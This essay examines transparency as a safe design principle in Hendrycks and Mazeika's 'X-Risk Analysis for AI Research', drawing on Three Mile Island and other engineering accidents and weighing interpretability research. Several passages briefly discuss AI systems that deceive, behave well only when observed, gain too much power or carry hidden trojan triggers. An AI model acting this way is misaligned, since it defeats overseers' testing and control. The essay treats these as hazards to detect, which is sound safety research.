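# Transparency as a safe design principle in Hendrycks and Mazeika's "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research"

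## The 2022 paper and its list of design principles

A safe design principle is a feature that engineers design into a system to make accidents less likely or less harmful. Examples include spare components and brakes that engage when the power fails. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) list seven principles that safety-critical industries have in common and suggest that they could also make AI systems safer. Transparency is one of the seven, and the list describes it in one sentence, as something that "improves our ability to understand and reason about systems".

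Dan Hendrycks was then at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mantas Mazeika at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They wrote mainly for empirical AI researchers who want to know how their work bears on existential risk (x-risk), meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, but also for outsiders who have to judge such research. Much AI safety work already aimed to reduce existential risk, but Hendrycks and Mazeika thought its discussion of risk lacked grounding and tended to rely on "a form of inchoate hazard analysis". This was a half-formed version of what engineers in other dangerous fields had long done systematically.

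As a remedy, Hendrycks and Mazeika borrowed the engineers' concepts. They argued for preparing early without asking readers to believe that catastrophe was likely, and they noted that some estimates at the time put the chance in the single digits over the next century. They cited a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Adding safety features late costs more and is sometimes impossible.

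### Hazards, risk and reliability

A hazard is a source of danger with the potential to harm. A failure mode is a particular way in which a system might fail. In a chemical plant, a tank of flammable liquid is a hazard and a leaking valve is a failure mode. How much risk the tank poses depends on what surrounds it, and Hendrycks and Mazeika express this in an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

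Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation "notional". The multiplication signs mean only that the terms interact, so the equation is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation. To reduce the risk from a chemical leak, for example, a plant's owners can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from populated areas, or vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing.

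An extended version divides the result by the ability to cope, meaning the capacity to recover from an accident. If people lose control of a very powerful AI system, that capacity may be zero, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk is then infinite. This is shaky mathematically, since dividing by zero doesn't show how likely the accident is. The practical point, that people cannot learn from an accident they do not survive, is more convincing.

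Hendrycks and Mazeika use "nines of reliability" for likelihood, which they take from a 2021 proposal by the mathematician Terence Tao. If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is k = −log10(1 − p). A system that works 99.9% of the time fails with probability 0.001, or 10^−3, so k = 3. Each additional nine cuts the chance of failure by a factor of ten.

If a technology has a 1% chance each year of ending civilisation, it has two nines of reliability, and civilisation can expect to last about 100 years. A third nine extends this to about 1,000 years. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that the calculation makes a simplifying assumption, that catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate. They use the calculation to argue that extra nines remain valuable when failure is permanent, whereas ordinary products eventually become reliable enough. However, nines of reliability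 don't measure how severe a failure would be. In his 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks points out that a game-playing AI and a self-driving car can both have three nines and carry very different risks.

### The seven principles

Hendrycks and Mazeika define all seven principles in a single short paragraph without examples, so the examples here come from other engineering sources.

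Redundancy means using similar components to remove single points of failure. The cables of a modern suspension bridge contain many wires, so the bridge stays up if a few break. This example comes from *Safe Design Principles*, a page in the online edition of the AI Safety Book textbook.

Defense in depth means layering several defenses, so that one can stop what another has let through. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, and the last, a low-voltage switch, held. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) tell the story in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* as a warning against relying on even a handful of layers. It is also a reason to care whether the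 layers are independent, since a single accident removed three of the four.

Two of the principles limit what any one agent, human or machine, can do. Under the principle of least privilege, agents have only the permissions and power that their tasks require. For example, an airliner's cockpit door stays locked during flight, and nobody enters without the pilot's permission. Separation of duties means that no single agent can control or misuse the whole system. Hendrycks imagines a laboratory with two chemicals that explode when mixed in large amounts. The laboratory stores them in separate cupboards and puts a different person in charge of supplying each one. He adds that the cupboards should have locks, because dividing the duties achieves little if everyone can still reach both chemicals.

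Loose coupling makes a failure in one component less likely to cascade rapidly through the rest, and it gives operators time to readjust. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains how air traffic control works this way. The system divides airspace into sectors that do not interact and strictly limits how one controller hands an aircraft to another. Controllers also keep ample distance between aircraft so they can correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous.

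Fail-safes are features that help a system fail gracefully. Air brakes are a standard example, and Leveson's (2006) MIT lecture notes, *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, include them in a long list. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so if the line breaks and the pressure drops, the brakes come on without anyone having to notice the fault.

The cockpit door also illustrates the last principle, transparency. Cabin crew know a code that lets them in if the pilot stops answering. AI Safety Book gives this as an example of transparency because the crew understand the system well enough to act when something goes wrong. If they didn't know the code, the lock that protects the pilot from intruders could also keep out help.

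### Where the list came from

The general framework draws most on the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) for the definition of a hazard and for the idea that safety is a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. They cite both that book and *Normal Accidents*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, for their claim that their concepts have proved successful across dozens of industries.

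Perrow is also their source for loose coupling. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In his account, two properties make a system prone to accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means that components can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly grasp. The other is tight coupling, which means that a change in one part rapidly alters many others. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in a system with both properties, and that people should not build such systems if the accidents would be extremely serious.

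For fail-safes, "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" cites Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), a manual on designing large computer systems. Its chapter on resilience shows that "fail gracefully" can mean opposite things. If a server cannot load its list of permitted users, it can let everyone in to keep the service running or let nobody in to keep it secure. The designers have to decide beforehand which harm they fear more.

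The sentence on transparency has no citation, but neither do the sentences on redundancy, defense in depth, least privilege and separation of duties. Hendrycks and Mazeika probably thought all five principles were too well known to need one. That is plainly fair for least privilege, which Cryptosmith's *Teaching with Design Principles* traces to a set of computer-security principles from 1975. The Google manual devotes a chapter to "understandability", an idea closely related to transparency. The chapter starts from the difficulty people have in reasoning about highly complex systems as a whole. Its wording is close to that of the 2022 definition, though this is weak evidence that the idea came from the manual.

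The engineering sources disagree about how much some of these principles are worth, but the list doesn't show this. Perrow distrusted redundancy because backups add complexity and encourage people to take risks. In 1966 the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan came close to a meltdown after a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Dulac and colleagues accept this criticism but think Perrow's conclusion was too pessimistic, since redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered. They rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly approaches to safety. The most effective, in their view, include removing hazards altogether, decoupling components and designing systems that people can control and monitor. Hendrycks and Mazeika put redundancy first but don't rank the principles, so their list is best read as an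 inventory.

### Three versions of the list

Hendrycks has published the list three times, with different contents each time. The second version is in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a paper for a general audience. The third is in Hendrycks's textbook, in section 4.3 of the printed edition and section 4.4 online.

| Principle | 2022 paper | 2023 overview | 2025 textbook |
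|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defense in depth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separation of duties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fail-safes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | No | Yes |
| Least privilege | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loose coupling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Antifragility | No | No | Yes |
| Negative feedback | No | No | Yes |

The 2023 list omits transparency, apparently because it is abridged. Hendrycks and colleagues introduce its five items as "some of these principles", and a few pages earlier they recommend transparency as one layer in safety engineering's Swiss cheese model, alongside anomaly detection, information security and other safeguards. In that model, each defence is a slice of cheese whose holes are its weaknesses, and an accident can happen only if there is a path through every slice. Transparency, previously a principle in its own right, is now part of defense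 in depth.

The textbook restores transparency and adds two principles, one of which is antifragility. Antifragile systems become stronger from adversity, as bones do under load. An industrial plant that investigates a major accident and changes its procedures is antifragile in this sense. Hendrycks warns that an AI system that keeps learning after its release can learn the wrong things. Microsoft, for example, designed its chatbot Tay to improve through conversation with Twitter users, but Tay was posting offensive remarks within hours of its launch in 2016, and Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours.

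Negative feedback mechanisms stabilise a system by counteracting changes, as sweating cools an overheated body. Hendrycks proposes monitors that detect when an AI system is gaining too much power and trigger a response, such as disconnecting it from the internet or resetting it to an earlier version. He also adds a caveat missing from the 2022 list, that some of the eight principles may be less useful, or even counterproductive, for certain kinds of system.

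"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" lists seven design principles, and neither antifragility nor negative feedback is among them. Many readers know the list in its eight-item form and may mistakenly credit that version to the 2022 paper.

Hendrycks does not explain in section 4.3 why loose coupling is no longer on the list. The omission is surprising if one accepts Leveson's view that decoupling is worth more than redundancy, and it may have been partly an oversight. One review question in the online edition of AI Safety Book describes a driver who stays well back from the car in front. The answer given is "loose coupling", a term missing from the list of key features at the top of the same page. The question may well be left over from an earlier draft, but either way it makes it less likely that Hendrycks considered the principle and rejected it.

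### Does the borrowing work?

One possible objection to a list drawn from dozens of industries is that AI is unlike most of them. Ee and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined the comparison with nuclear power, the industry that uses defense in depth most prominently. Nuclear engineers want their layers of defense to be independent of each other and diverse in design, as well as redundant. Redundancy was not enough in the Fukushima disaster, where one tsunami disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several of the backup batteries.

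Some of this transfers poorly to AI systems. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pump will break down, and a second pump helps because the two seldom break down together. Software does not wear out like a pump. Its errors are design errors, as Leveson puts it in her lecture notes, so a copy of a faulty program has the same fault. Writing several different versions and letting them vote helps less than one might hope, because the versions share many faults. Ee and colleagues therefore judge hardware redundancy less applicable to the most advanced AI systems. They add that reactors have a few well-understood designs and their accidents tend to follow a standard course, while AI systems vary much more in how they work and fail.

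The objection applies directly to redundancy as Hendrycks and Mazeika define it, since "similar components" are the ones most likely to fail together. In the textbook, Hendrycks instead suggests using variety in AI, through a "moral parliament" in which simulated representatives of different moral theories negotiate and vote, so that no single theory dictates what an AI system does in an extreme case. This avoids the problem of identical copies, but it would still fail wherever the theories, or the system simulating them, shared a blind spot.

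Ee and colleagues think the general principles of nuclear safety remain useful to AI developers, but they object to copying its specific measures. They recommend cybersecurity as a closer model, since the technology there also changes quickly and defenders face adversaries who search for weak points. This seems right, and it weakens the 2022 list less than one might expect, because part of the list already comes from computing. Least privilege is an old rule of computer security, and the citation for fail-safes is to a software manual. The objection mostly doesn't apply to transparency, whose value does not depend on components failing independently or on anyone knowing how often they fail.

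## What transparency means in the design of safe systems

The one-sentence definition in the 2022 paper covers three abilities: seeing what state a system is in, understanding what one sees, and predicting what the system will do next. People can have some of these abilities without the others. A driver can see from the dashboard that the engine is getting hot without knowing that the cause is a coolant leak, or know about the leak without knowing how many more miles the engine will last.

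In 2014 a reactor exploded at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, even though the plant's protection devices all worked as designed. The people running the plant lacked all three abilities. Leveson (2026) describes the accident in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. The operators were restarting the plant after maintenance, and the reactor had too few temperature sensors to pick up the hotspots forming inside it. They saw alarms and pressure fluctuations but thought both were normal during a restart. They had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and because the reactor seemed to be starting too slowly, they added heat. Nobody expected a runaway reaction, because everyone believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactor, could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this to be true, but the catalyst's composition had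 changed since then and nobody had repeated the tests.

### Controllers and their models

Leveson explains accidents like this with control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a process within set limits. In her account, a controller can be a person, a computer program or a company's management. It needs a goal, ways to observe and affect the process, and a model of how the process works and what state it is in.

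A thermostat has all four. Its goal is a set temperature, it acts by switching the heating on and off, and a sensor measures the room's temperature. Its model contains little more than the current temperature and the target. When the room gets colder, the sensor reading updates the model, the thermostat compares the new temperature with the target, and the heating comes on. As the room warms up, the cycle repeats until the two temperatures match.

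A human operator's model is far richer, but Leveson thinks it must hold the same types of information: the current values of the important variables, the relationships between them, and the ways the process can change. These match the three abilities fairly well. Sensors mostly help with current values, so adding sensors alone gives operators only part of what they need. Operators learn the rest through training, manuals and experience.

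Accidents often happen when the model of a process doesn't match the process itself. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* believed the car-deck doors were shut, so he left the mooring with them open. Software on the Mars Polar Lander treated sensor noise as a sign of touchdown and shut off the descent engines while the spacecraft was still above the surface. Both commands would have been correct if the models behind them had been accurate. A model may be wrong from the start, because of poor training or bad programming, or become wrong later because the feedback that should correct it is false, late or missing.

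Older machines provided much of this feedback without anyone planning it. In a train cab, a flickering gauge needle showed the driver that the engine's valves were opening and closing, and that the gauge was connected and the needle could move. Electrical controls let operators work further away, but designers then had to decide in advance what operators would need to see. Leveson points out that designers who fail to foresee a situation may also leave out the information needed to handle it. This is a good reason to treat transparency as a design principle, since operators can't easily add a missing instrument during an emergency.

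### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, pressure rose in the cooling system, and a relief valve opened as designed. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

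A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that a signal had gone out to close the valve. In Leveson's terms, the light fed the controller's own command back to the controller and carried no information about the process. The plant had acquired the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, so somebody had recognised the need for feedback and then measured the wrong thing. IChemE's *Three Mile Island incident summary*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and calls the "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy. (Leveson's book also uses the accident as an example, but describes a command to open the valve, which is the wrong way round.)

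The plant also had no instrument that showed whether water covered the reactor core, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The vessel was always full in normal operation, so nobody had seen a need for one. The staff instead assumed that the core had enough water if the level was high enough in the pressurizer, a separate tank that controls the system's pressure. During the accident, the pressurizer level was high while the core was losing water.

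The operators worried that the pressurizer would fill completely, which they had been trained to avoid. They cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100, leaving much of the core uncovered for long periods. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the flow alone, even with the valve stuck open. The reactor partially melted, although the small radioactive releases had no detectable effects on health.

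A better light would probably have prevented this, but the operators also misread other evidence. The pipe leading from the valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's emergency procedures gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. However, a leaking valve had been heating the pipe before the accident, so high readings seemed normal. The instruments also showed the cooling water's pressure and temperature, which together meant it was turning to steam, but the operators had no specific training in the dangers of this condition.

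An engineer had come close to predicting the accident. In 1977, a valve of the same type stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant while that reactor was running at only 9% power. The engineer, who worked for Babcock & Wilcox, the supplier of both reactors, then wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power could quite possibly uncover the core and damage the fuel. Neither the company nor the regulator told other plants what operators should do, so the warning did not help the operators during the accident.

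### Can operators have too much information?

The same accident supports the objection that transparency can backfire, because more information can make operators less able to understand a system. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell far behind events and at one point jammed. The panel was hard to read even on ordinary days. A shift supervisor testified that the control room never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

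A panel like this isn't transparent in Hendrycks and Mazeika's sense, because it doesn't improve anyone's ability to understand the system. The objection therefore only works against people who measure transparency by the amount of information on display. But if transparency means whatever turns out to help understanding, designers can't tell beforehand from the principle which displays will help. They have to test displays with operators, in the conditions that matter. The firm that designed the control room at Three Mile Island had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it, and had never systematically evaluated the room for use in a serious accident.

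Information can do harm even without overloading people. A US government report on thousands of near accidents in aviation looked at a sound that alerted pilots to their altitude. The investigators found that crews who had the alert paid less attention to altitude and overshot their assigned level more often. They recommended disabling it on all but a few long-distance flights. The alert was a single, simple sound, so better filtering would not have solved the problem.

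Leveson has a similar worry about predictor displays, which use a fast simulation to show operators where a process is heading. These displays directly support the third ability, prediction, but operators who rarely see them fail may stop making their own predictions. She also cites psychological research suggesting that people retain information better when they have to work out its meaning. The display that is clearest for reacting quickly may therefore be poor for learning how the system works, and a designer may have to choose which of the two to support.

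### The textbook's definition and the cockpit door

In section 4.3.7 of his textbook, Hendrycks defines transparency as people knowing "enough about a system to interact with it safely". His example is an aircraft's autopilot. A pilot should know how it works, how to turn it on and how to override it, so that they can override it when necessary and don't turn it on or override it by accident. He applies the same idea to AI, where understanding better how systems make decisions internally could help operators stay in control and anticipate poor or deceptive decisions.

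The 2022 definition counts anything that improves understanding, while the textbook's requires enough understanding for safe interaction. The textbook's definition also makes transparency depend partly on the people who use the system. An airline could make an autopilot more transparent in this sense by training its pilots better, without changing the aircraft. Such training is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with the idea of a safe design principle as a feature that engineers build into a system.

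The review question in AI Safety Book about the cabin crew's entry code shows how broad the newer definition is. The book gives only "Transparency" as the answer, even though the question allows for more than one principle.

Part of the example does fit. The pilot's replies are feedback, and the crew can infer from silence that something may be wrong, though not whether the pilot has collapsed or the intercom has broken. But the code gives the crew access rather than understanding. Without it, they would be stuck outside even if they knew exactly how the lock worked and could see through a window that the pilot was unconscious. If they had the code, they could get in with no idea how the lock worked.

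The code is therefore mainly a means of intervening, which Leveson treats as a separate condition for control. It is also a limited exception to least privilege, which is the reason the door is locked. The answer is defensible under the textbook's definition, since knowing the code is part of knowing how to interact with the door safely, but it is much harder to defend under the 2022 definition, because a code doesn't help anyone reason about an aircraft.

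### Anomaly detection, open design and disclosure

Anomaly detection means noticing that a system is behaving unusually. Hendrycks and Mazeika value it because it can reveal new failure modes and trigger a fail-safe when an AI model encounters an unfamiliar situation. But it doesn't require understanding the system, just as a smoke alarm works for someone who has no idea what is burning. At Three Mile Island, many alarm lights each signalled a different malfunction, and the operators still didn't know that they were losing coolant. Anomaly detection also misses a system that is always dangerous in the same way, because such a system produces no anomalies, and only someone who understands it will see the problem.

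Open design is one of the computer-security principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, in the same list as least privilege. It holds that the security of a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers being ignorant of how it works, but on something smaller and easier to guard, such as a password. The cockpit door follows this principle if everyone can know that an entry code exists but only the crew know the code. Open design differs from transparency because a design can be published and still be too complicated for anyone to follow, while operators may fully understand a design that is kept secret. Another principle in the 1975 list, "psychological acceptability", is closer to transparency. It holds that interfaces should match the user's mental picture of what they are trying to protect.

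Public disclosure is different from transparency, which informs the people who operate a system. A company can provide either without the other. For example, it can publish a great deal about a system and still leave its operators confused. Disclosure can still improve safety, but less directly, through auditors and regulators.

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, had already sorted some of these ideas in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), using four strategies from engineering: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Transparency isn't one of the four. He placed interpretability, the use of models that people can understand, under inherently safe design. This strategy removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as an airship does by using helium instead of hydrogen. If people can read a model, they can notice that it relies on a quirk of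 its training data and remove that reliance before anyone uses it. He placed open data under procedural safeguards, along with the design of the user's experience. In Varshney's scheme, understanding a model helps mainly before the system starts work, whereas Leveson's requires feedback to keep the controller's model accurate for as long as the system runs.

### Why someone has to be able to act

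In both schemes, transparency prevents an accident only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system acts hazardously in 1% of its tasks, which gives it two nines of reliability. Engineers add a truthful readout of what the system is about to do, and an overseer uses it to stop 90% of the hazardous actions. The rate falls to 0.1%, or three nines. If the readout shows nothing in half of the hazardous cases, the overseer stops only 45% of the hazardous actions, and the rate falls only to 0.55%, or about 2.3 nines (−log10(0.0055)). If nobody can stop the system, the rate stays at 1%, however good the readout is.

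These figures assume that the readout doesn't change how carefully the overseer works, but the altitude alert suggests that it might. Suppose the system's underlying rate of hazardous actions was 2%, and the overseer's own checks caught half of them, leaving 1%. If the overseer drops those checks and relies on the readout, which misses half the cases, the rate becomes 2% × 0.55 = 1.1%, slightly worse than with no readout.

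The readout also has to be accurate, and operators need some way to check it. Leveson argues that people cannot monitor an automated system if all their information about it comes from the system itself. Her example is the US missile-warning centre in Cheyenne Mountain, where computers several times indicated a nuclear attack because of bad information. The staff discovered the error only because they could contact the satellite and radar sites directly and learn that the sensors were working and had detected no missiles.

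An overseer needs time and authority to act, as well as a switch. Leveson adds that a computer under human supervision must make its decisions at a rate people can follow, so even a perfect readout would not let an overseer intervene in a system that finishes its work in a millisecond. However, someone else can act on the information later. At Three Mile Island, a data recorder preserved a large amount of information about the accident that was useful to investigators. Babcock & Wilcox had installed the recorder temporarily when the plant started up and had never removed it. The regulator did not require plants to have one.

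## How the paper connects transparency to interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained AI model. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this research "transparency", the same word they use for the design principle, but they draw little other connection between the two. They never argue that studying the inside of a neural network is a good way to apply the principle.

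Hendrycks and Mazeika describe transparency in three places. In their list of design principles, transparency improves people's ability to understand and reason about systems. Later they name it as one of three broad categories that could cover much of AI safety research, along with AI security (helping models cope with adversaries) and machine ethics (building systems that behave ethically). Its aim there is "to help humans reason about and understand AI systems", nearly the same definition applied to AI. In Appendix B.4 they treat it as a specific research problem, which involves "gaining clarity about the inner workings of AI models" and making models easier for people to understand.

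Only the appendix mentions models' inner workings, and an operator may need to understand other things more urgently. Hendrycks and Mazeika place B.4, the transparency research problem, under monitoring, which covers research that identifies hazards in AI systems. Another monitoring problem, interpretable uncertainty, aims to express a model's confidence in a form people can understand and trust. They compare this to calibrating the dials in a chemical plant, because operators who can't rely on a dial may ignore its warnings. This comparison is closer to the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island than anything in B.4 is, so transparency as a design principle covers more than transparency as a research problem.

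Hendrycks and Mazeika explain how anomaly detection, their running example, relates to safe design principles. For instance, it supports defense in depth because engineers can layer it with other safeguards. They have no similar passage on transparency.

### The research problem and its test of success

Appendix B.4 gives three reasons for the research. Transparency tools could uncover deception, help identify emergent capabilities (abilities that a model's designers didn't anticipate), and help people direct powerful AI systems and anticipate their failure modes. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts that Hendrycks co-wrote, covers the same research problems and adds a fourth reason. If people can no longer understand AI systems, they may lose authority over the systems' decisions.

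Deception is probably the best of these reasons, because ordinary testing is weakest at detecting it. Elsewhere in the 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika mention that Volkswagen programmed its engines to reduce emissions only when monitored. An AI system that behaved well only when observed would also pass its tests, but someone who could read its internal workings might still catch it.

This explains the demanding test of success in B.4. Good tools would let a person predict how a model would behave in various situations "without testing it". The essay *The limited upside of interpretability* objects that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is generally to run it in that exact environment. But developers can't safely do this when a failure would be permanent, and they rarely need an exact forecast. An engineer can tell that a bridge will collapse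 under a certain load without knowing where each piece will land. The essay also accepts that coarser models might make some limited predictions reliably.

### The missing argument

To get from the design principle to this research, Hendrycks and Mazeika would need something like four premises:

1. Operators need to understand a system to keep it safe.
2. Neural networks are opaque.
3. Research tools can make neural networks understandable.
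4. Operators will use what they learn.

Accidents like the one at Three Mile Island support the need for only a modest understanding of a system. The operators there needed a few key facts about the valve and the coolant, but not a complete theory of the plant. Hendrycks lists several criticisms of transparency research in the series, including the question of why researchers don't work directly on detecting deception or hidden functionality, which seems more tractable. Understanding how a model works is one of several routes to safety.

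The opacity of neural networks is much less controversial, though its cause differs from that at Three Mile Island, where an instrument was missing. Engineers can look up every number in a neural network, which makes it easier to observe than a brain, but they don't know what most of the numbers mean. Hendrycks's textbook shows that this problem arises even with simple methods. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, can break photographs of faces into a set of "eigenfaces" that combine to form any face. A few seem to represent lighting or facial hair, but most don't correspond to any feature that people can name.

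Opacity causes problems besides accidents. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, points out that it prevents the use of AI where the law requires an explanation for each decision. It also limits what scientists can learn from a model that correctly predicts DNA or protein sequences.

### Low expectations

Whether research tools can overcome this opacity is the weakest link in the argument, and Hendrycks and Mazeika were themselves pessimistic about it. They gave each of twelve research problems one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability, meaning how much progress additional resources would bring. They advise individual researchers to consider the product of the three. Transparency has the lowest product of the twelve, as these examples show:

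| Research problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |

Hendrycks explains the scores in the series. Transparency is important because people could control models far better if they understood them intuitively. It isn't neglected, since it has a large research community and plenty of funding, including tens of millions of dollars from the US defence research agency DARPA. Its tractability is low because the field had struggled "to find a solid line of attack throughout its existence" and had missed its own goals, such as using transparency tools to find special functionality that another person had implanted in a model. It also lacked metrics, so it was hard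 to tell whether the field was making progress.

Honest AI ties for the highest product, even though it partly involves working out what models hold to be true, "perhaps by analyzing their internal representations". Hendrycks and Mazeika must therefore have seen some promise in looking inside models. They seem to have been more optimistic about looking for one particular thing than about trying to understand a model in general.

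In Appendix D.1, Hendrycks and Mazeika also explain that the scores are for an individual choosing where to add effort. They warn research communities and grantmakers against using the scores in the same way, because a crowded problem would become neglected if everyone abandoned it. If this happened to transparency, its product would rise from 3 to 9, which is still half the score for honest AI. The dots are rough estimates, so small differences between products mean little, but the current sixfold gap between transparency and honest AI is harder to dismiss.

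The paper is also inconsistent about what transparency is for. Appendix B.13, which matches research problems to the hazards they could reduce, lists transparency as a way to help identify emergent functionality. Under deception, it lists honest AI, anomaly detection, research on trojans (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off) and cooperative AI, but not transparency. Yet B.4 gives deception as the first reason for transparency. This may be an oversight, or Hendrycks and Mazeika may have expected honest AI research to address most of the risk of deception.

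### Looking for one concept at a time

A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika helped develop a method that fits this preference for narrower targets. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed a "top-down" approach to transparency in *Representation Engineering*. They studied representations, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, instead of tracing what individual neurons do.

To find the representation of honesty, for example, researchers give a language model pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they tell it to act as an honest or a dishonest person. For each pair, they record the model's internal activations as two lists of numbers, h⁺ and h⁻, and calculate the difference h⁺ − h⁻. Principal component analysis then finds the direction v along which these differences vary most. When the model processes new text with activations h, they calculate the score h · v, which shows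 how far the activations point in the "honest" direction. They can also add a multiple of v to the activations to change the model's behaviour. A survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), treats these as the method's two steps, reading and control.

Zou and colleagues increased honesty in this way and raised the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points over its unaided performance, beating all earlier methods. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The gain suggests that the model's activations contained information about the truth that was missing from its ordinary answers, and it is evidence that tools can make a network more understandable.

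But the method measures only what researchers have chosen to look for, so it is better suited to detecting deception than to finding unexpected capabilities. The prompts are also artificial. In the series, Hendrycks had listed the criticism that honesty research goaded models into lying in contrived situations. The same criticism applies here, since a direction that separates instructed honesty from instructed dishonesty may not detect a lie the model tells without being instructed to.

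### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

The main alternative is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer a network from the bottom up. They look for features, which are directions in the network's activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as "this is in Paris", and then for circuits, the computations that connect features. In one well-known case, researchers traced how a language model uses the names earlier in a sentence to predict "Mary" after "John gave a drink to". Because they derived the circuit from the model's weights, they had more reason to think it was the mechanism the model really used.

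Faithfulness matters because an explanation can be convincing but wrong. Hendrycks's textbook gives saliency maps as an example. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision, and they often look sensible. But many look much the same when researchers generate them from an untrained network with random weights, so they can't be showing what the trained network learned. Hendrycks is more favorable toward circuits, but he doubts that researchers could combine explanations of a trillion neurons into an understanding of the whole model.

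Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go much further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay published by AI Frontiers. They describe the returns from a decade of interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent". In one of their examples, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried another dataset. In another, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those neurons performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

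Their most recent example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations using as few active units as possible, in the hope that each unit will represent one concept. Google DeepMind researchers gave this work lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results, including a test on detecting harmful intent in which the tool did worse than a simple baseline. (The newsletter version of the essay says that the company deprioritised its work on mechanistic interpretability, which makes a decision about one method sound like a decision about the field.)

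Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the goal is unrealistic. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out almost everything, including the rare cases where danger often lies. This is a good argument against summarising a whole model in a paragraph, but a less persuasive one against explaining a single behaviour, just as an investigator can explain why one valve stuck without describing the rest of the plant.

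They recommend representation engineering instead, and list its successes without mentioning any failures. They also note that models often keep working when researchers remove entire layers, and conclude that individual components reveal little. But this doesn't rule out circuits, because a model might keep working without a layer if it contains several circuits that do the same job.

Hendrycks and Hiscott call it a mere assumption that AI reasoning happens through processes people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a philosophical defense of mechanistic interpretability in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that there is a well-defined way to assess how well an explanation fits a model. If they are right, researchers can at least detect wrong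 explanations, which went unnoticed for a long time with saliency maps. However, the explanations may still be too long to use.

The practical reply is stronger. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases in which studying a model's internals led to better models. In 2013, two researchers used a new interpretability method to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. More recently, the discovery of "induction heads", which help language models continue repeated patterns, led to improvements in a different type of model.

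These cases make "roughly nonexistent" look too harsh, but they create a problem for anyone using the 2022 paper's framework. Several improve general capabilities, which Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to avoid where possible. Hendrycks had said in the series that transparency research was having no impact on capabilities, which is an advantage in that framework. The more interpretability helps researchers build better models, the less of this advantage it has.

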